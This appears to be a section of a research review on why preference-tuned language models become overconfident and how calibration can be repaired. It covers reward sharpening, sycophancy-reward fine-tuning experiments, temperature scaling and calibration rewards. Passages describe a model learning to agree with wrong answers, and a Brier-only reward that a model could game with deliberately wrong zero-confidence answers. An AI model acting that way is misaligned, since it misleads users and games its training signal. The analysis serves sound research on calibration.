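| Starting probability of the favoured answer | After a scaled gap of 1 | After a scaled gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 45% |
| 30% | 54% | 76% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 70% | 86% | 95% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

A scaled gap of 2 turns a 70/30 split into about 95/5. If the favoured answer is still right 70% of the time, a model that was perfectly calibrated is now about 25 points overconfident.

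*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* uses the same exponential tilting operation in its theory of why base models are calibrated. The log loss determines the tilt in pretraining, which favours calibration, but the reward determines it in preference fine-tuning, and a higher reward can come with a worse log loss.

The formula can produce underconfidence as well as overconfidence. Suppose the reward favoured the right answer on every question by a scaled gap of 2. Where the model's 70% answer was right, its probability would rise to 95%. Where it was wrong, the other answer would rise from 30% to 76% and become the model's choice. The model would then be right every time with an average confidence of 89%, so it would be underconfident by 11 points.

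That result requires the model to identify which answer would earn the reward. On new questions, it may be unable to distinguish the 30% of cases in which its likelier answer is wrong from the other 70%. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the likelier answer to such questions earns 0.7 on average and the other earns 0.3. With a β of 0.2, the scaled gap is again 2, and training moves the model from 70/30 to 95/5.

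Preference fine-tuning can make a model overconfident even when the reward is completely accurate, because giving the likelier answer more often earns more reward than matching the odds. Suppose one answer has a 70% chance of being right and the other has a 30% chance. A model that gives them 70% and 30% of the time is right in 58% of its responses, while one that gives them 95% and 5% of the time is right in 68%. The second model is more useful to someone who sees one response per question.

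### Confident wording and vanishing alternatives

The reward usually comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's choices to predict which response people would prefer. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) found that the reward models it tested gave higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, whether or not the answer was right.

The sharpening formula implies that even a modest bonus for confident wording has a large effect. If a model expresses high confidence in half its responses before fine-tuning, and such wording receives a scaled bonus of 1, fine-tuning raises that share to 73% without making the answers more accurate.

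Leng and colleagues also found that models were overconfident in the percentages they stated after RLHF. They started from versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF, which let them compare each model before and after the preference step. Their explanation, that RLHF rewards confident wording, fits stated confidence well. It is less convincing for the token probabilities on a multiple-choice test, where the response is a single letter and there is no confident wording to reward.

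*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao et al., 2025) proposes that the overconfidence comes from preference collapse, in which a tuned model strongly favours certain responses and nearly stops producing the alternatives. This explanation does cover multiple-choice tests, because the paper finds that the collapse carries over to them and the model puts almost all its probability on one option, whether or not it is right.

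Preference fine-tuning can make a model strongly favor a response that people only mildly prefer. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual way of turning choices into rewards, sets the reward gap at ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Tuning divides this gap by β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If the model starts at 50/50 and β is 1, tuning moves it to 60/40, which matches people's preferences. If β is 0.1, the gap becomes 4.1 and the model moves to 98/2, so it produces B only 2% of the time even though 40% of people prefer it.

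The six open models fit this account, since three of them had an ECE close to the highest that overconfidence can produce. But their developers used several kinds of training, so we can't conclude from these figures that preference collapse was the cause.

### Higher confidence in the model's own answers

A chat model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense asked models how confident they were that a proposed answer to a question was correct. The same answer appeared as the model's own reply in one version of the prompt and as part of the user's message in the other. They did this for all four options of each MMLU question, so three-quarters of the proposed answers were wrong.

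The six open models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. Their confidence rose by an average of 15.8 points for P(True), 18.1 for stated percentages and 26.8 for phrases such as "somewhat high". The confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also rose, by 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points on the same measures. The stated percentage rose by only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B but by 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B.

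Only one of four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the answers appeared to be the model's own, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. It ranged from 135% to 243% when the answers came from the user. The models were overconfident in both cases, but more so when the answers appeared to be their own.

The researchers suggest that when an answer appears in a model's own reply, the model treats that as evidence that it had good grounds for the answer. This inference would be reasonable in an ordinary conversation, but it was misleading here because the researchers had written the answers into the model's replies, including options the model would not have chosen.

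The result is also the opposite of what pure sycophancy would produce, which is more confidence in the user's answers. But the experiment compares two prompts given to the same tuned model, so it doesn't establish that preference fine-tuning causes the effect. The chat template also added only 2.7 points to ECE in the test of answer probabilities, so higher confidence in the model's own replies can't be the main reason the tuned models were worse calibrated in that test.

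Asking for confidence directly did not remove the difference between base and tuned models. With the chat template, the tuned version had a higher ECE than its base version in all 18 comparisons, which covered six models and three ways of asking. This is compatible with Tian and colleagues' finding that GPT-4's stated percentages were much better calibrated than its answer probabilities, because they compared two kinds of confidence within tuned models and did not test whether tuning had made the stated percentages worse.

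### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

A model rewarded for agreeing with people may learn to be confident in claims it would otherwise doubt. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether such training also harms calibration on ordinary questions. The study compared an untuned copy of Qwen3-8B with two tuned copies. One learned from 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers. The other was trained with Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. This second copy earned 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer in the prompt, lost 1 for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging.

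All three copies then answered the same 1,000 MMLU questions, with no wrong answers planted in the prompts.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 9.7 points | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Correct trivia answers | 53.9% | 9.9 points | 8.1 to 13.0 |
| Reward for agreeing with wrong answers | 54.9% | 10.3 points | 8.2 to 13.5 |

ECE was 0.6 points higher in the model trained with a reward for agreement than in the untuned model. If the training had made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 38% of the time. The experiment provides almost no evidence of an effect, and the "collapse" in the paper's title describes a possible outcome of stronger training, not this result. The test was too small to rule out a moderate effect, since each interval is about five points wide.

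A clear difference would have been hard to interpret because the reward included a bonus of up to 0.5 points for wording that sounded certain, so either agreement or confident wording could have caused the difference. The starting model also seems to have been instruction-tuned already, and it corrected the planted answer in two of three sample prompts before the experiment began. Sahoo suggests that this resistance weakened the effect and that longer training might strengthen it.

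### Supervised examples and checkable answers

Most chat models go through supervised fine-tuning before preference fine-tuning, so comparing base and chat models measures the combined effect of both. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* separates the two effects by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. Nakkiran and colleagues measured each version's confidence from repeated answers. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

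This fits their theory, which predicts good calibration for models trained on the log loss but makes no prediction for other models. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the same log loss as pretraining, and DPO doesn't. A model could stay well calibrated after DPO, but nothing in the training ensures that it will. The comparison covers only one line of models, so it can't show how often DPO worsens calibration.

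Supervised fine-tuning can probably harm calibration too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites a 2023 study in which Zhu and colleagues identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes of miscalibration. The log loss encourages calibration on the training examples, which may differ from the questions people ask later. If a developer trains on a small set many times, the model may become confident because it has memorised the answers, as the older image classifiers did.

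Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, such as maths problems with a known solution, replaces people's preferences with a test of correctness. This removes any bonus for confident wording, but it can still sharpen a model's probabilities, as the 70/30 example showed. It can also discourage a model from admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues made this point about benchmark scoring. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that calibration will keep getting worse as long as developers train for accuracy and don't measure calibration.

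*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO more directly, by training separate copies of an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on the same data. The data covered seven benchmarks and included questions about whether the model's own answers were right. The paper recommends supervised fine-tuning when users need reliable confidence.

Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy in this experiment, but according to the paper, it did so by raising accuracy "without addressing the underlying calibration issue". The gap also narrows when a model that always gives the same high confidence becomes more accurate. A lower calibration error after this kind of training is therefore weak evidence that the model has become better at judging its answers. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning,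 so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of that earlier training on a well-calibrated base model.

The effect may also depend on how hard the problems are. Base models that reason step by step tend to be underconfident in maths, so sharpening could improve their calibration. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts agree on an answer, and training raises this to 95%. On easy problems, where that answer is right 98% of the time, the gap between agreement and accuracy shrinks from 38 points to 3. On harder ones, where it is right 70% of the time, the model goes from 10 points underconfident to 25 points overconfident.

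Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar split among tuned models that reasoned before answering, which were underconfident on primary-school maths (GSM8K) and overconfident on harder problems (OpenMathInstruct-2). Sharpening would explain this split, but the models had different mixtures of training, so other explanations are possible.

Results for finished reasoning models can't settle the question, because neither Wei and colleagues' test of o1-preview nor *Reasoning about Uncertainty* compared a model before and after reinforcement learning.

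### Whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones

A model can become overconfident while its confidence remains just as useful for finding errors. If tuning adds the same scaled reward gap to the log-odds of the likelier answer on every two-option question, all the confidence levels rise but stay in the same order. With a scaled gap of 2, for example, 60% becomes 92% and 80% becomes 97%. AUROC stays the same because it depends only on that order, while ECE gets worse.

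If the reward gap varies for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as style, the ranking of answers by confidence can change. An answer at 60% confidence with a scaled gap of 3 rises to 97%, but one at 80% with a gap of 1 rises only to 92%. When many answers swap places, AUROC falls as well. Measuring AUROC alongside calibration error can help show whether tuning has only inflated a model's confidence or has also made it less informative about correctness.

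Some evidence suggests that a model's probabilities keep most of their information about correctness after fine-tuning. In *Know When You're Wrong*, reinforcement learning raised accuracy and left AUROC comparable, at 0.809. A 2025 paper by Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh concludes that the probabilities of chat models "are miscalibrated but still predict correctness" on multiple-choice questions.

Cox and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on two sets of open questions. They collected 12 answers to each question and used the variation in meaning among them to measure uncertainty. The chat model's AUROC was clearly lower on both sets.

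| Questions | Prompts | AUROC, base | AUROC, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | One wording, 12 answers | 0.875 | 0.792 |
| TriviaQA | Six wordings, two answers each | 0.881 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions | One wording, 12 answers | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| Natural Questions | Six wordings, two answers each | 0.779 | 0.731 |

Part of this loss may come from how uncertainty was measured. If a model gives its main answer 70% of the time, 12 sampled answers will all match on only about 1% of questions. If tuning raises that 70% to 95%, they will all match on about half. Those questions all get the same measured uncertainty, so they can't be ranked against each other, even if the model's exact probabilities still differ.

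The results with several wordings partly support this explanation. Rewording the question barely changed the base model's AUROC but raised the chat model's by four or five points, closing about half the gap between them. The chat model's answers therefore still contained some information about its errors that repeating a single prompt did not reveal. The remaining gap of about five points could be a real loss or could reflect a difference in which questions the two models get wrong.

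## Improving calibration while accuracy stays fixed

Developers can remove much of a model's overconfidence without retraining it, at least on questions like those they used to fit the correction. Temperature scaling takes the least compute and doesn't change which answers the model chooses. Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, train it further, or change how benchmarks score its answers, but these methods can change accuracy too.

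The Brier score is a fair way to evaluate a recalibration method that doesn't change a model's answers, because with accuracy fixed, only calibration and resolution can change the score. A method that gives every answer the same confidence can bring ECE close to zero, but the Brier score also penalizes the lost resolution.

Calibration improvements look small in the Brier score because its calibration term squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. In Chidambaram and Ge's test, temperature scaling cut an ImageNet classifier's ECE by almost three-quarters but its Brier score by only about 3%.

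### Fitting one temperature

To choose the temperature, researchers find the value that gives the lowest log loss on questions with known answers that they did not use for training. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that a single best value exists as long as the model gets at least one of these questions wrong. At that value, the model's actual loss equals the loss expected under its own probabilities. Sumler and colleagues' calibration measure is the difference between those two losses, so it is zero on the questions used to choose the temperature, however well or badly the temperature corrects the model's probabilities.

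If the model gets every question in the fitting set right, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, which pushes all its confidence towards 100%. This can easily happen by luck when the fitting set is small. One precaution is to keep the temperature at 1 or above, so that rescaling can't make the model more confident.

Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number, so the highest score stays highest. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear rescaling guarantees this. Matrix scaling, for example, calculates each option's new score as a weighted sum of all the old scores plus a constant, which means fitting 20 numbers for four options and 10,100 for 100 options. Guo and colleagues found that matrix scaling raised ECE from 16.5 points to 25.5 on the same 110-layer ResNet whose calibration temperature scaling had greatly improved. They expected this, because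 fitting so many numbers to a small set of examples leads to overfitting.

Matrix scaling works better with few answer options. Sahoo fitted it to an untuned copy of Qwen3-8B on 200 multiple-choice questions, and ECE on another 800 fell from 10.1 to 6.0 points. Accuracy also rose, from 55.0% to 56.5%, so a better Brier score could come partly from better answers.

Temperature scaling lowered ECE in 18 of the 19 combinations of network and dataset that Guo and colleagues tested. The exception was a network that already had an ECE below 1 point. Temperature scaling can occasionally make ECE worse, as Galil and colleagues found for some image classifiers, because the temperature is chosen to minimise log loss instead of ECE.

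A single temperature can also correct a language model's calibration after preference fine-tuning. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that an RLHF-tuned model looked very badly calibrated, and that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several separate tasks. They warned that heavier training might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could correct.

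The example in which RLHF raised a confidence of 60% to 92% and one of 80% to 97% shows how that could happen. If the answers are still right 60% and 80% of the time, a temperature of 2.4 lowers the 97% to about 80%, as it should, but lowers the 92% only to 73%, which is 13 points too high. Restoring the 60% would take a temperature of about 5.9. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, avoid the limit of a single temperature by predicting a separate one for each token. They report calibration at least 10% to 50% better than with earlier methods on three benchmarks.

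### What rescaling does to the order of answers

When questions have more than two options, temperature scaling can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence, which can change AUROC. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) shows why with a four-label example.

| Picture | Probabilities of the four labels | Confidence at temperature 1 | Confidence at temperature 0.3 |
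|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45%, 40%, 10%, 5% | 45% | 59% |
| B | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 40% | 77% |

The model starts out more confident about picture A than picture B, but its top label leads the runner-up by only 5 points for A, compared with 20 for B. Lowering the temperature makes that lead affect confidence more, so the model becomes more confident about B than about A.

Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually improved AUROC on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. The models that benefited tended to have fitted temperatures below 1, and those with temperatures above 1 tended to get worse. An overconfident chat model needs a temperature above 1, so the result gives little reason to expect scaling to help its confidence separate right answers from wrong ones.

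Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, are more pessimistic about rescaling in general. They trace excess AURC, a model's shortfall from a perfect ranking, to five sources: inherently ambiguous questions, the model's limits, ranking errors, chance, and practical problems such as a change in the data. Rescaling can help only with the ranking errors, and it rarely reorders answers enough to make much difference. In their experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking. Methods that used richer information about each input did better at ranking.

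Someone who cares mainly about ranking can choose the temperature that gives the best ranking. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) picks the temperature with the lowest AURC on held-out examples. AURC doesn't measure calibration, so the resulting confidence may not be usable as a probability.

### Asking for a percentage

Temperature scaling needs a model's probabilities, which many companies don't release, but anyone can ask a model how confident it is. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than answer probabilities in some tests but not all. A prompt that asks for an answer and a confidence percentage together may change the answer, so accuracy is certain to stay the same only if the user asks for the percentage after the model has answered.

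Results for newer models don't support using stated confidence as a general remedy for poor calibration. The models that Michael and colleagues tested in 2026 were overconfident on average, and those on the Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard had much larger calibration errors. However, these results don't show that token probabilities would be better.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a stated percentage depends on whether the model has any internal sign of its uncertainty and whether it puts that sign into words accurately. Fixing one may not fix the other. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) raised language models' temperature to the maximum and found that they still preferred phrases expressing certainty to those expressing doubt.

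Developers can also rescale the percentages. A temperature of 2 turns a stated 95% into 81%, for example. But if a model states 95% for most of its answers, right and wrong alike, those answers all move to 81%, and readers still can't use the percentage to tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

### Fine-tuning for calibration

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* proposes calibration-aware fine-tuning, which trains a model further with an objective that includes calibration. This changes the model's weights and therefore its answers. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared calibration-aware fine-tuning with temperature scaling and their own method on four open models trained with RLHF or DPO.

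When the training and test questions came from the same multiple-choice collection, calibration-aware fine-tuning raised accuracy by 5 to 12 points but left ECE at about 24 points for every model. In the same setting, temperature scaling, which fits a single number, reduced ECE to between 2 and 6 points without changing accuracy. Jin and colleagues were testing a rival method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

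Their own method, CALM, trains a model on correct answers with a loss adjusted to make the model spread its probability more widely. They trained it on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses, and tested it on multiple-choice questions. Average ECE across the four models fell from 17.1 to 7.8 points. Mistral 7B's accuracy also fell, from 59.8% to 51.6%, while the other three models' accuracy changed by less than 2.5 points. Jin and colleagues accepted any settings that kept more than 80% of the original accuracy, so the method trades some accuracy for calibration. Results for Llama 3.1 and Mistral varied noticeably between runs.

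A model's own confidence can also serve as the reward. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025), the model generates ten responses to each question and is trained to prefer those whose final answer it gave most confidently, without any check on whether they are right. Gemma 2 2B's ECE on easy science questions fell from 16.1 points to 5.1, while accuracy stayed at 97%. At that accuracy, overconfidence can add at most 3 points to ECE, so the model must have been mostly underconfident at the start, and making it more confident improved its calibration.

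The result on the maths problems in GSM8K is less encouraging. A Qwen 2.5 model's accuracy rose from 53.7% to 58.6%, and its ECE fell from 42.9 points to 41.9. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose from about 97% to nearly 100%, and ECE fell only because accuracy rose slightly more.

### A reward for calibration

Damani and colleagues (2025) proposed a reward that includes calibration directly. The model gives an answer and a confidence c, and it earns

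reward = y − (c − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is correctness minus a Brier penalty.

The penalty on its own would encourage cheating. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence has no penalty at all, while an answer with an honest confidence of 70% has an average penalty of 0.21. The correctness term removes this incentive. If an answer has probability q of being right, its expected reward is

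q − [(c − q)² + q(1 − q)] = q² − (c − q)².

Because the Brier score is strictly proper, the model does best to give a confidence c equal to q, the probability that its answer is right. Its expected reward is then q², which is 0 for a deliberately wrong answer, 0.09 for an answer with a 30% chance of being right, and 0.49 for one with a 70% chance. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

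This wouldn't hold with a larger penalty. If the Brier penalty counted double, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being correct would score 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong one would still score 0. Replacing the Brier penalty with log loss would have the same effect, since the honest answer would average about −0.31.

Even the correct version gives only a weak incentive to improve accuracy on very hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10% increases the expected reward by only 0.0075, compared with 0.05 if the model were rewarded only with 1 point for each right answer. Since the reward trains for both accuracy and calibration, a better Brier score afterwards doesn't show which of the two improved.

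### Penalising confident errors in benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to stop rewarding guesses. Under their proposal, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses a number of points, k, that the instructions state in advance. An answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of q − k(1 − q), so answering pays only if

q > k/(1 + k).

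| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 of a point | 25% |
| 1 point | 50% |
| 3 points | 75% |
| 9 points | 90% |

Most benchmarks use the first row, where even a wild guess is worth making. AA-Omniscience's index uses a penalty of 1 point.

A single penalty tests only whether the model's confidence is on the right side of one threshold. With a penalty of 3 points, a model scores no higher for distinguishing an answer that is 76% likely to be right from one that is 99% likely. Testing the same model with several penalties would check its confidence at several thresholds.

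This scoring is closely linked to the calibration reward. If the threshold is t, we can rescale the points so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. These are the gains and losses of the user who acts only on answers whose confidence is above her threshold. Their average over all thresholds is (accuracy − Brier score)/2, which is half the average reward in Damani and colleagues' scheme. Training on that reward therefore prepares a model for every penalty at once.

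Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense would instead report a calibration score next to each benchmark's main result, which they consider compatible with penalising wrong answers. There is good reason to do both, because a single penalised score would hide how much the model knows. For example, if a wrong answer loses 1 point, a model that declines a question it has a 40% chance of getting right raises its expected score on that question by 0.2 but lowers its expected accuracy by 0.4.

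### The reported effects side by side

The table lists the reported effects on each measure, with dashes for missing figures. The Llama 3.1 rows come from the test that used Alpaca for training.

| Repair and model | Accuracy | ECE, in points | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, 110-layer ResNet (Guo and colleagues) | Unchanged | 16.5 to 1.3 | – | – |
| Temperature scaling, ImageNet classifier (Chidambaram and Ge) | Unchanged | 9.4 to 2.6 | 0.227 to 0.220 | – |
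| Temperature scaling, 523 ImageNet classifiers (Galil and colleagues) | Unchanged | Usually lower | – | Usually higher |
| Matrix scaling, Qwen3-8B (Sahoo) | 55.0% to 56.5% | 10.1 to 6.0 | – | – |
| Stated confidence in place of answer probabilities, ChatGPT (Tian and colleagues) | – | 14.0 to 6.8 | – | – |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 (Jin and colleagues) | 66.8% to 64.1% | 17.8 to 17.1 | – | – |
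| CALM, Llama 3.1 (Jin and colleagues) | 66.8% to 64.5% | 17.8 to 10.5 | – | – |
| Reward for own confidence, Qwen 2.5 (van Niekerk and colleagues) | 53.7% to 58.6% | 42.9 to 41.9 | – | – |

Most of the missing entries are in the last two columns, which, unlike ECE alone, would show whether a repair helps users find a model's errors.

### Is calibration too easy to count as safety progress?

Guo and colleagues could fit a temperature in a fraction of a second. If such a small adjustment removes most of the calibration error, critics can reasonably ask why a lower error should count as progress in safety. Jin and colleagues' results show how strong this objection is and where it stops applying. The table gives ECE in points on multiple-choice questions.

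| Model | No scaling | Temperature fitted on similar questions | Temperature fitted on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 17.8 | 2.2 | 25.1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 5.8 | 2.9 | 9.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.2 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5 | 5.6 | 27.4 |
| Average | 17.1 | 4.2 | 17.0 |

Fitting a temperature on similar questions removed about three-quarters of the error, though the test set for that column was somewhat smaller. A low ECE on familiar questions is therefore weak evidence that a developer has achieved anything difficult, and a new method should at least beat a temperature fitted on the same data.

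Fixing calibration this way is easy, but it can still prevent harm where people act on a model's confidence. It also meets Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard for safety research because it doesn't improve general capability.

The last column of the table answers the complaint better. When the temperature came from Alpaca, scaling made no difference on average, and it made two of the four models worse. Alpaca's responses are free text, so the format changed along with the subject, and the test can't show which change was responsible. Kadavath and colleagues' single temperature worked on several tasks, which suggests that a temperature sometimes transfers, but a developer can't assume that it will. If accuracy drops on a new subject but the raw scores don't, the scaled model will be as confident as it was on the old subject.

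Improving calibration without changing accuracy is even harder for free-form answers. Temperature scaling keeps the answer fixed when a model picks the highest-scoring option from a list, but raising the temperature while a model writes changes which words it samples and can change the answer. Mattei and Loureiro also argue that, contrary to common belief, a higher temperature does not always make a language model's text more varied. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard defining confidence and correctness for open-ended text as an unsolved problem.

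Jin and colleagues tested calibration on short free-form answers. They sampled several responses to each question and used the share that agreed in meaning as a measure of the model's confidence. After training on one set of factual questions and testing on another, CALM had an average calibration error of 6.7 points, compared with 8.5 for the original models. The error for calibration-aware fine-tuning was 11.1 points, even with the best setting for each model. The original models were already fairly well calibrated on this test and were difficult to improve on.

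Rescaling also does little to show which answers are wrong. In the invented model with 1,000 answers, the most confident group has 400 answers, with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 80%. Perfect rescaling would relabel those answers as 80% confident. A user who kept only that group would then know how many errors to expect, but would still get the same 400 answers and the same 80 errors.

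Separating right answers from wrong ones more reliably requires information that the output probabilities don't contain, some of which may be available inside the model. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) trained a small network to predict, from a language model's internal activity, how far each option's probability was from the truth, then used the predictions to correct the probabilities. On four benchmarks that the small network had not trained on, ECE fell by an average of 49% across three 7-billion-parameter models. Accuracy also improved by 14%, so some of the reduction in ECE may have come from better answers. Using the small network only to score the model's original answers, and measuring AUROC, would show how much it helps detect errors.
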